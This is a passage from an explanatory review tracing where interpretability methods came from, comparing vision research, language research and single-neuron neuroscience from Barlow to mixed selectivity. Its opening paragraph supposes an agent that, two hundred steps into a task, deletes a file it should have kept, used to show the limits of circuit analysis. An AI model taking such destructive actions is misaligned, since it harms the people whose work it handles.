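Agents are a problem for all three groups. A circuit, in the sense used in the proofs, reproduces what a network does with a given input, but that covers only one of the many passes in an agent's run. Suppose that two hundred steps into a task, an agent deletes a file it should have kept. A correct circuit for that step might show that the model was following a note it had written to itself an hour earlier, but the researcher would still have to find out why it wrote the note.

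## How much of interpretability came from vision research

At least two research communities now study the internals of language models, and only one of them started with images. The other grew out of language research and was examining text-processing networks several years before *Zoom In* appeared. The claim that interpretability began with vision is therefore true of only some researchers and methods.

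### From image networks to Anthropic

In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon wanted to know what it had learned. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show which patterns activated its filters. Early layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns, much as Hubel and Wiesel's scheme would suggest. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place this work among the first modern attempts to understand a network's internals.

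The practice of interpreting a neuron by the inputs that activate it most also spread from research on image networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) traces the use of both optimized images and dataset examples to early work on these networks. Some early researchers used pictures that people had already labelled with concepts and checked which concept best matched a neuron's activity. Researchers later applied the same approach to neurons in language models.

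Most people who tried to explain image networks made saliency maps. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), "interpretability" usually meant saliency maps in 2020, when "machine learning" mostly meant image classification. As a rough measure of vision's dominance, Saphra had found that papers at a leading machine-learning conference that year referred to the main computer-vision conference over three times as often as to any of the main language conferences. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate his work on circuits from saliency maps, which other researchers had begun to distrust. His programme came out of vision research but was partly a reaction against how vision researchers explained their networks.

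The programme moved to language models because its researchers did. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, where he worked on feature visualization and helped found *Distill*, the online journal that published much of this research. He then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Dario Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and the other founders made interpretability central to the company and focused it on language models. In 2021 the team worked out some basic mathematics for transformers and found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. They also studied single neurons, as they had in image networks. A few clearly stood for a word or concept, but most responded to a mixture of them.

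Interpretability work on language models also took its vocabulary from vision research. The series of articles on image networks was called *Circuits*, and Anthropic's series on language models was called *Transformer Circuits*. People still talk about features in language models as if they were edge detectors feeding into higher-level concepts. But the word "circuit" now also covers mechanisms that are very different from the curve detectors and don't combine simple detectors into a complex one. One of the best-known examples lets a model continue the sequence A B A B A with another B. Some attention heads search for an earlier A, and others attend to the token that came after it.

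Olah's other analogy, between networks and computer programs, has nothing to do with the brain. He was using it by 2015, and his team based their first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability on it in 2021. That year, he wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that he didn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience". Some of the group's tests were familiar from visual neuroscience, but the group was not made up of neuroscientists applying their training to neural networks.

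### Sharkey's two waves

Sharkey (2025) makes a much broader claim of inheritance in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. A paradigm, in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability has always had one, although people often say it doesn't have one yet. In Sharkey's view, the field took its paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the research tradition that models thought with networks of simple units.

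His list of inherited concepts includes that networks represent things at all, that many neurons can share a representation, that the same neurons can hold overlapping representations, and that abstract representations build on less abstract ones. The methods match as well. Interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most excite a unit, as Hubel and Wiesel did, and switching off part of a model resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. The two fields also have similar standards for a good result. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

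Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves:

- The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that neural networks had any understandable structure inside, so it was a contribution just to find some and document it. The wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons, which made it impossible to describe a network by listing what each neuron detects.
- The second began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers studied superposition in small networks as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features, and directions in a layer's activity replaced single neurons as the main thing to study.

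By 2025 he thought the second wave was in a crisis of its own. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. A feature in a smaller dictionary tended to split into several in a larger one, which suggested that neither dictionary consisted of the basic units. Using the features for practical tasks had given mixed results.

Sharkey tentatively proposed a solution that his own team was developing, called parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activity. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible to handle any one input. For example, if one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect how the network answers a question about something else. He noted that neuroscientists have rarely studied connection strengths this way, and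 guessed that this is because synapses are so hard to measure. If so, the method would suit artificial networks and could not easily have come from neuroscience.

The waves are a useful description of what Olah's community worked on. The claim about where the ideas came from is weaker, and several commenters challenged it.

One commenter with a background in neuroscience pointed out that most of the concepts on the list date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped much more than they do now. Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to develop the idea of distributed representations, once worked in a psychology department. AI researchers who use these ideas may have inherited them from their own field. The commenter also doubted that general methods such as ablation are much evidence of neuroscience's influence, because interpretability researchers would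 almost certainly have found them without computational neuroscience. The commenter was less sure about some more specific practices, such as compressing the activity of many neurons into a few dimensions and looking for loops in the result.

Another commenter objected that the history left out explainable AI, the older and larger field that studies how to explain what machine-learning systems do. The commenter argued that the new name mainly served to distance Olah's work from methods with known weaknesses, and that his successors then ran into the same weaknesses.

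Sharkey had already conceded much of this. He called his framing subjective and said that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably conclude that it has no paradigm yet. He also doubted that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field much time.

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for his account too. Neuroscientists had been describing something similar, called mixed selectivity, since perhaps 1998. If interpretability researchers had taken over the paradigm, these neurons shouldn't have caused a crisis. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation", but a simpler explanation is that many interpretability researchers didn't know the neuroscience. That would also explain why people who studied image networks repeated neuroscience's early steps, as Hu and colleagues put it, "despite these precedents". Two groups that study many connected units,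 and can measure how active each one is, may well try the same things in the same order.

Working on image networks probably did narrow what researchers noticed in one respect. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak explained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, by studying how their activity moves from state to state. Sharkey suggested that interpretability researchers overlooked this work because it was too close to neuroscience. Adam Shai answered that the method applies only to recurrent systems and probably can't work on an ordinary convolutional network, which has no such sequence of states. Sharkey agreed this was fair. So researchers who studied image networks had little use for one of the few methods that treated computation as a process over time.

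### Olah's appeal to neuroscientists

If interpretability were a branch of neuroscience, one might expect neuroscientists to recognize it as theirs. Olah tested this with his keynote at Cosyne in Lisbon and Cascais in March 2026. He asked that the talk not go online. The description below relies on a single attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, written about a month later from notes taken in a dark auditorium.

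Olah spoke by video link and began by listing his worries about AI, including authoritarian governments using it to hold power and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He said people had two to three years to influence how AI turns out. He repeated his request for help between descriptions of Anthropic's research. At the end he showed a photograph of the physicist Enrico Fermi and his family leaving fascist Europe, and said he felt a kinship with Fermi.

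The attendee didn't think it went well. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted mocking memes in the conference chat. Someone at a dinner later said the memes were in poor taste. The attendee thinks the mismatch arose because many of the people who wanted to understand intelligence in general have since left neuroscience for AI, where there is far more money.

This is weaker evidence about the two fields' methods than it may seem. The attendee saw a clear resemblance between Anthropic's features and neuroscience's "gnostic" cells, but was exasperated by the claim that a few AI researchers get to decide things for everyone else. The hostile questioner's reasons may have been similar or quite different.

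Other neuroscientists have been more welcoming. Lindsay (2023) suggested that they look to interpretability for new methods, since both fields want to connect what happens inside a network to what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, called the subject a challenge common to artificial and biological intelligence. Each field can therefore take ideas from the other, which makes it even harder to say which field they belong to.

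### The separate line from language

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, had their own reasons for looking inside neural networks. Most of this account comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers who think newcomers have often ignored their community.

Part of it begins with word vectors. In 2013 a program called word2vec made it popular to represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Arithmetic on these lists turned out to be meaningful. In the standard example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this arithmetic in steering vectors, which people now use to change how a language model behaves. To make a model more polite, for instance, one can compute

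v = (average activity on polite text) − (average activity on rude text)

at some layer, and then add a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes. Nothing in this procedure requires a neuron, or even a single direction, that detects politeness in the way a curve detector detects curves. It only requires that moving the activity in a certain direction has a consistent effect.

Early enthusiasm for word vectors faded once critics found that many of the vectors' interesting properties had little to do with the behavior of software that used them. Word frequency also heavily influenced the vectors, so two words could be close together for reasons unrelated to meaning.

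From about 2016, NLP researchers published detailed studies of recurrent networks, then the standard design for text, and many of these studies concerned syntax. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is nearer, so a network that gets this right must track more than the last noun. Other researchers examined individual neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported a neuron that tracked whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative.

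These studies of neurons drew partly on vision research. Barez and colleagues describe the search for bracket and quotation neurons as an extension of Zeiler and Fergus's approach, and NLP researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods from vision. Researchers had therefore applied the idea of localized detectors to language networks at least five years before Olah's group began studying those networks.

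Probing was a larger part of the NLP work. A researcher runs sentences through a network, records its activity for each word, and trains a small program, called a probe, to predict some property of each word from that activity. Given "the cat meows for dinner", a probe for parts of speech should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If it does well on new sentences, the activity contains the information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. Some probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Researchers responded with simpler probes and better comparisons, and some removed the information from the network to see whether its behaviour changed.

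Google released the transformer BERT in 2018, and so many people studied it that the work became known as BERTology. Probes suggested that its early layers represent surface features of the text, later ones syntax, and the last ones meaning. Davies and Khakzar call this the pipeline hypothesis, because older language software processed sentences in that order. Researchers could expect stages in a language model without thinking of the visual cortex, whether or not BERT works this way.

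Researchers also studied attention, which was invented for machine translation. Several studies found that some of BERT's attention heads followed grammatical relations. Other researchers questioned whether attention scores explain a model's output at all, and the debate went on for years.

By the time Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, NLP interpretability had a popular annual workshop and its own track at the field's main conference. NLP researchers had little contact with Olah's wider circle, whose members, until mid-2023, mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Many of these newcomers had come from outside machine learning because they worried about dangerous AI, and their tutorials often started the history of interpretability in 2021 or 2022. NLP researchers noticed the gap when the newcomers began to publish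 in the usual venues, and in 2023 one of them, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing".

Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead of studying small parts, drew the same complaint. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, welcomed the work but said it failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. He saw this proposed alternative to the habits of vision research as a continuation of work in his own field.

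Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident and say that Olah's methods were new to computer vision but directly continued existing work on language. They assign papers to one community or the other by the authors' networks and backgrounds, which requires some judgement. Barez and colleagues also describe separate lines of research that later converged, but Saphra is a coauthor, so this is not independent confirmation.

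### Where the present methods arose

Sorting the methods by origin gives a mixed picture:

| Method | What a researcher does | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | Collects the inputs that excite a unit most | Visual neuroscience, then image networks |
| Feature visualization | Optimizes an image to excite a unit | Image networks |
| Saliency | Estimates how much each part of the input mattered | Mainly image networks |
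| Circuit analysis | Traces how connected parts produce a behaviour | Image networks, with an analogy from software |
| Probing | Trains a second program to read information from activity | Mainly language research |
| Steering vectors | Adds a direction to a model's activity | Language research, from word-vector arithmetic |
| Attention analysis | Examines which words a head draws on | Machine translation |
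| Activation patching | Copies activity from one run of a model into another | Causal inference, first applied to language networks |
| Ablation | Switches a part off | General experimental practice |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrites activity as a sum of a few learned items | Sparse coding, from neuroscience and signal processing |

Some of these entries simplify a complicated history. In the 1990s, for example, researchers extracted simple machines with a fixed number of states from small recurrent networks, work that Barez and colleagues regard as a forerunner of circuit analysis. Sources also trace sparse autoencoders to different fields. Amodei says they came from signal processing, Sharkey credits computational neuroscience, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse codes too.

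Activation patching is perhaps the clearest case of a central method that owes little to vision. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher records the model's activity on the first sentence, runs the model on the second, and replaces the activity at one layer and position with the recorded version. If the model now answers "Paris", the recorded activity carries information that affects the answer. The reasoning comes from the study of cause and effect, in which researchers ask what would have happened if a single variable had been different. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the method's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, though many people credit it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models.

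"Vision-first" therefore accurately describes Olah's community and the practice of naming units by what activates them. It is partly true of circuits research, which began with image networks but soon expanded to include attention heads. Researchers have since applied the newer form of circuit analysis to image networks. The label is false of the field as a whole, but it can seem true because Olah's community has brought in so many of the newer researchers, who often learn that community's history as if it were the whole field's.

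NLP researchers spent years arguing over whether probes find information that a network uses, whether attention scores explain anything, and what to do about polysemantic neurons. Only the last of these could be a habit borrowed from vision. The first two concern methods that began with language, and they resemble the complaints people now make about sparse autoencoders. If vision were the main source of the trouble, those methods should have fared clearly better on language models.

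## Single-neuron recording from visual cortex to prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists applied methods from early vision research to other parts of the brain long before AI researchers applied them to language models. They have recorded single neurons in V1, areas that respond to faces, memory areas, and the prefrontal cortex, which deals with rules, plans and decisions. Their results are a good test of the idea of localized detectors. If the idea suits only early vision, single neurons should explain V1 well and become less informative in higher areas.

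### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The physiologist Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), turned the idea into a theory of perception. He summed it up in five statements, which he called "speculative dogmas":

1. To understand a nervous system, study how individual cells interact, because behaviour depends on the organization of those interactions.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
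3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Development and experience match these features to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the many high-level neurons. Each of these corresponds to something about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

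The fourth statement is close to the idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that represents only one's grandmother. The name comes from a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother. The patient loses the concept of his mother, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. In Barlow's less extreme version, a scene activates several high-level neurons, much as a sentence contains several words, and each neuron can help represent many scenes.

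The fifth statement would justify the common interpretability practice of working out what a neuron detects from the inputs that excite it most. If a high firing rate means high certainty, those inputs are also the clearest examples of what the neuron detects.

### How much of V1 the standard model explains

By 2005 physiologists broadly agreed on a standard model of a V1 neuron. Like a unit in a convolutional network, the model neuron takes a weighted sum of its input and replaces a negative total with zero. It also squares positive totals and divides the result by the activity of neighbouring neurons.

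Models of this family predict responses to simple patterns well. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) describes an experiment on complex cells in cats in which the predicted best orientation was within about 4 degrees of the measured one. The models predict responses to natural scenes much less well. When monkeys watched films that imitated natural viewing, the best conventional models accounted for about 40 percent of the explainable variance in V1 neurons' responses, where 100 percent would mean predicting everything except random noise. In V4, a visual area a few stages further on, a preliminary figure was about 10 percent, although that model ignored the timing of responses.

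Bruno Olshausen and David Field thought even the figure for V1 was too flattering, because physiologists had studied an unrepresentative set of neurons. Someone lowering an electrode into the cortex tends to stop at a neuron that fires a lot. But spikes use so much energy that the average neuron can't fire often, which means that quiet neurons must be common. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), estimated that researchers had missed 50 to 60 percent of neurons because they fire too rarely. They had missed another 5 to 10 percent because the electrical signals were too small, and a similar share because the neurons did not respond to the stimuli. Allowing for overlap, he put the share they had sampled adequately at 40 percent. Since models explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in those neurons, the share of V1 that anyone understood was between

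0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or roughly 15 percent.

This estimate is rough and probably pessimistic, because it counts every missed neuron as completely unexplained, although some may behave like the neurons physiologists already know. Olshausen's reasons for doubt are more useful than the number, and several also apply to artificial networks.

Experimenters cannot test a neuron with every possible stimulus. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, with 64 levels of brightness, allows 2³⁸⁴ different images, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Experimenters therefore choose stimuli that fit their ideas, and the results can make those ideas look better than they are. Even the division into simple and complex cells may partly reflect the use of bars of light to test them.

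A neuron's response depends on more than the stimulus in its receptive field. In an experiment on 122 V1 neurons, a textured background outside the receptive field reduced the response by 34 percent on average. In the layer of V1 that receives most of the signals from the geniculate body, those signals make up less than 5 percent of the excitatory input, and most of the rest comes from other neurons in the cortex.

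Physiologists disagreed about how serious this was. Another part of the review by Carandini and colleagues treats the known failures of the simple-cell model as an irritation that does not call for a very different kind of model. Olshausen thought the errors were of a kind that small repairs could not fix. In the geniculate body, a simple linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. In V1, comparable models miss some bursts entirely and predict others that never happen. He concluded that a good model of one neuron would have to include the activity of the neurons around it.

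Some of the shortfall came from choosing too simple a filter. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* reports that models with more complex shapes in their first stage predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons much better than models with Gabor filters. These models still describe neurons one at a time. But the older results show that "responds to vertical edges" can be a true description of a neuron and still leave most of its activity in natural scenes unexplained.

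### Describing V1 and V4 neurons in words

Modern AI lets researchers test neurons on far more images than Olshausen could have used. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) did this for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, and its results are some of the best recent evidence for single neurons.

The researchers started with a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained on recordings made while monkeys looked at natural images to predict how the neuron would respond to an image. They ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and, for neurons that usually fire at a steady rate, the 15 with the lowest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described these photographs in detail and then used the descriptions to write a short hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron. For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis was a prominent,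 high-contrast shape like an eye.

They tested each hypothesis by having an image generator draw new pictures from it. Because the descriptions often got position and scale wrong, they shifted, rotated and resized each picture to suit the neuron. They did the same to random photographs for comparison. The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture whose predicted response was in the most extreme 5 percent for natural images.

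| Aim | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Excite a V4 neuron | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| Suppress a V4 neuron | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| Excite a V1 neuron | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| Suppress a V1 neuron | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions of V1 neurons were mostly about edges, stripes and contrast, although nobody had given the system physiologists' existing findings about V1. Descriptions of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture. Lad and colleagues argue that earlier experiments may have made single neurons look less interpretable than they are, because a neuron can seem to lack a clear preference until it is tested with the right image. They say their results don't settle whether single neurons or populations are the better unit of study.

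Nobody showed the new pictures to a monkey, so these results apply to the twins and haven't been tested in real neurons. Each V4 twin was a weighted sum of units from the middle of a network trained to recognize photographs, with the weights chosen to imitate a real cell. Similar twins have predicted real responses well in other experiments, but the images, the describer, the generator and the twins all reflect similar collections of photographs and may share the same blind spots. The study also left out neurons that the twins predicted poorly, including almost half of those recorded in V4.

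The test is easier than the one V1 models failed in 2005. A description passes if it leads to a picture that strongly excites the neuron, even if it can't predict the neuron's response to an ordinary street scene. Lad and colleagues show that most of these neurons have a describable best stimulus, which is a large part of what Barlow expected, but they don't show that the description explains the neuron's everyday activity.

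### What a face cell signals

Beyond V4, physiologists found cells that looked even more like Barlow's high-level neurons. Rolls (2000) describes neurons in the monkey temporal lobe that respond to faces but not to edges, bars or other complex objects. These findings raised the question of whether one or a few such cells can identify a particular person or a larger group is needed.

Le Chang and Doris Tsao at Caltech answered this for one set of face areas in 2017. They described each face by its position on 50 numerical scales, so that every face was a point in a 50-dimensional space. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, they showed 2,000 such faces to two macaques and recorded 205 neurons. Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, report that each cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position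 along a single axis in this space. In symbols,

r = r₀ + g (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀)

where the f's describe the face, the a's give the direction of the cell's axis, r₀ is a baseline and g sets the scale.

If faces varied on only two scales, a cell whose axis is (0.8, 0.6) would respond to a face at (5, 0) with 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and to a face at (2, 4) with 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4. The two faces may look quite different, but the cell responds equally to both because they differ only in a direction it is insensitive to. Real cells behaved this way too. For instance, a cell whose axis involved the width of the nose and the size of the eyes would not respond to a change in the shape of the lips.

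This differs from the older "exemplar" view that many people had held, in which a face cell responds most strongly to one face, and more weakly the more a face differs from it. Tsao told The Scientist in *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* that people used to think "neurons are coding specific identities". On the new account, a population of cells encodes identity together. Each cell's response gives one equation about the face, so about 200 cells give more than enough equations to solve for 50 unknowns. Chang and Tsao used the recordings to closely reconstruct the faces that the monkeys had seen. They also call the axis code more efficient, robust and flexible than an exemplar code, in highlights reprinted in Bownds (2017), *Cracking the brain's code for facial identity*.

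Barlow's fifth dogma fails for these cells. A higher firing rate means that the face lies further along the axis, and a low rate is just as informative as a high one. Interpreting a cell by its strongest responses can also mislead. If a researcher recorded a cell's responses to photographs of twenty people, the cell would respond most to the person whose face lay furthest along the axis, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it was that person's cell.

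Recording single neurons still worked extremely well. A simple equation predicts each cell's response to new faces, which is more than most V1 models achieved with natural films. Researchers had misunderstood what the cells encode, and corrected this by varying faces systematically instead of searching for the faces that each cell responded to most. The success may also depend on the stimuli, because the equation covers faces within a space that Chang and Tsao built and doesn't predict how the cells respond to a crowded room.

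### Concept cells and grandmother cells

The cells that best fit Barlow's fourth dogma are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Quian Quiroga (2013) explains in *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* that electrodes developed at UCLA let researchers record individual neurons in these patients.

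In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed such patients pictures of people, animals, objects and places. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to the other people shown. Another responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A face and a written name share no visual features, so this neuron's activity can't depend on what the stimulus looks like. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

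Simple arithmetic suggests that concept cells are not grandmother cells, although they look like them. Suppose the region contains a billion neurons, and researchers test 1,000 of them with pictures of 100 people. That makes 100,000 combinations of a neuron and a person. If each person had exactly one neuron, each combination would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being a match, and the researchers could expect 0.0001 matches, or one in every 10,000 such studies. If each person had 50,000 neurons, they could expect five. Because researchers have found concept cells, the arithmetic suggests that each concept involves many neurons. Ouellette's *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* reports an estimate of 20,000 to 100,000 neurons per concept from researchers including Quian Quiroga and his coauthor Christof Koch.

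The same limits on testing make it hard to show that a neuron responds to only one concept. A patient knows thousands of concepts but sees only about a hundred pictures in a session. The neuron that responded to Aniston later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. It may have been part of a group of neurons representing the programme or the association between the two actresses.

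A 2005 commentary, which a mailing list reposted as *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell*, suggests that the real issue is "sparseness", meaning how few neurons are active for any one object. Activity is broad in early visual areas and more selective in later ones. The argument is then more about how sparse each area's activity is than about whether grandmother cells exist. Barlow likewise expected a small selection of neurons to be active and never required there to be only one.

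Concept cells are the clearest evidence that localized detectors exist beyond early vision. They are many stages from the retina, and their responses are easier to describe than those of most V1 neurons. The cells probably have more to do with remembering people than with recognizing them, because people with severe damage to the medial temporal lobe, where these cells are found, can still recognize familiar faces and objects. Someone who traced the visual hierarchy upwards, expecting each stage to produce a more complex detector, would have found such a detector in these cells but could easily have mistaken them for the last step of seeing.

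### Why prefrontal neurons mix variables

Looking for one describable thing that each neuron responds to works much less well in prefrontal cortex than in visual cortex. Many prefrontal neurons respond differently to the same stimulus depending on which rule applies. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that many prefrontal neurons must serve several tasks. When monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part in it. If each neuron could serve only one task, a monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks, but monkeys can learn more than that.

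Another reason concerns what other neurons can do with the signals. Suppose a task has two variables, A and B, each either true (1) or false (0), and the animal should act only when exactly one of them is true. Neuron 1 fires 10 times a second when A is true, and neuron 2 does the same for B. A downstream neuron adds up their firing rates, multiplied by weights w₁ and w₂, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. This is called a linear readout, and no choice of weights will make it work:

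- To fire when only A is true, it needs 10w₁ > t. To fire when only B is true, it needs 10w₂ > t. Adding these gives 10w₁ + 10w₂ > 2t.
- To stay silent when both are false, it needs 0 ≤ t. To stay silent when both are true, it needs 10w₁ + 10w₂ ≤ t. Adding these gives 10w₁ + 10w₂ ≤ 2t, which contradicts the line above.

A third neuron that fired at 5A + 5B would not help. It responds to both variables, but it only repeats half of neuron 1 plus half of neuron 2. The mixing has to be nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the other. A neuron that fires only when both are true is enough:

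| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 (A and B together) | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, the downstream neuron now fires in exactly the right cases. There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into "act" and "don't act". The downstream neuron can produce 14 of them using only the first two neurons, and all 16 when the third is added. The activity of neurons 1 and 2 puts the four conditions at the corners of a square, and neuron 3 lifts one corner off the plane. Neuroscientists say the representation has gained a dimension.

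In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made from monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other and had to remember them and their order through a delay. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it picked out the two objects in the right order by looking at them. With four possible objects, there were 12 sequences, which made 24 conditions across the two versions.

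Many of the neurons responded to combinations of the task version, the first object and the second object. The team then altered the data so that a neuron's average firing no longer depended on one of these variables, such as the task version. This removed the selectivity that a conventional analysis looks for, but they could still decode the variable from the population.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one fires at 10 when A and B match and at 0 when they differ, while the other fires at 10 when B is true and at 0 when B is false. Averaged over B, each fires at 5 whether A is true or false, so neither looks selective for A. Yet each of the four combinations of A and B produces a different pair of firing rates, so the two rates together determine A.

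There are 2²⁴ ways, or about 17 million, to divide 24 conditions into two groups, and the team also estimated how many of these a linear readout could achieve. The mixed population supported far more of them than a population of specialized neurons would have, because its activity had more dimensions. When the monkeys made errors, the number of dimensions collapsed, although the identities of the objects could still be read from the activity. The monkeys seem to have kept the information, but in a form they couldn't use. This is a correlation, however, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the errors and the collapse.

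This result, more than any other from the brain, limits what a catalogue of detectors can achieve. The recordings still came from individual neurons, but listing what each neuron responds to on average failed to explain the population.

A later paper, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022), found only limited nonlinear mixing in either area, although more in prefrontal cortex. This may not undermine the theory, since one nonlinear neuron out of three was enough in the example above, but it suggests that tasks and methods of analysis affect how common such neurons seem. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) still treats nonlinear mixing as a standard property of prefrontal neurons.

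It is also unclear how random the mixtures are. Neurons that received random combinations of inputs would have mixed selectivity without learning, and a description of each one would be nearly worthless. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that fixed random wiring only partly explains the recordings. A model reproduced the pattern better once its connections changed by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens links between cells that are active together. The mixtures therefore seem to have some structure that researchers could try to describe.

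Defenders of single neurons can also reply, as *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* notes, that an apparent mixture might be a response to a variable nobody has discovered yet. Neuron 3, for example, looks mixed to someone thinking about A and B, but it is a good detector of "both are true". Whether a neuron counts as a detector therefore depends partly on which words the researcher has available. This is a fair point about any one neuron, but it is less helpful when hundreds of neurons each need a different and increasingly awkward description, because the list of descriptions is then no simpler than the activity it was supposed to explain.

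### Decisions as paths through a space

Mixed selectivity concerns what a population of neurons represents at one moment. Decisions also take time, and in 2013 Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues showed how much a decision can depend on the way the population's activity changes over that time.

The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers. Recordings from in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements contained information about both motion and colour, whichever one the monkey was supposed to ignore. This suggested that the brain does not block the irrelevant information before it reaches the neurons that make the decision.

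The researchers explained this by treating the whole population's activity as one point in a space with an axis for each neuron. As the neurons' firing rates change, the point traces a path, or trajectory. They found directions in this space that corresponded to motion, colour and the monkey's choice. Motion and colour evidence each moved the point along the corresponding direction, but only the relevant kind moved it steadily towards a choice.

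A simplified version of the calculation is

change in choice = s₁ × motion + s₂ × colour

where the cue sets s₁ and s₂. Suppose the motion evidence is 3 to the right and the colour evidence favours the left target by 2, which makes it −2. When motion matters, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so the choice moves 3 to the right. When colour matters, s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, so it moves 2 to the left. The evidence going in is identical both times.

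To find out how neurons could do this, the team trained a recurrent network on the same task and analysed it with Sussillo and Barak's method. In the network, the cue changed how the population responded to input, so that relevant evidence left a lasting change along the choice direction while the effect of irrelevant evidence faded. The team could inspect this mechanism only in the network. Because the network's trajectories resembled the monkeys', they inferred that the brain might work the same way. Hubel and Wiesel's wiring diagram was a similar inference.

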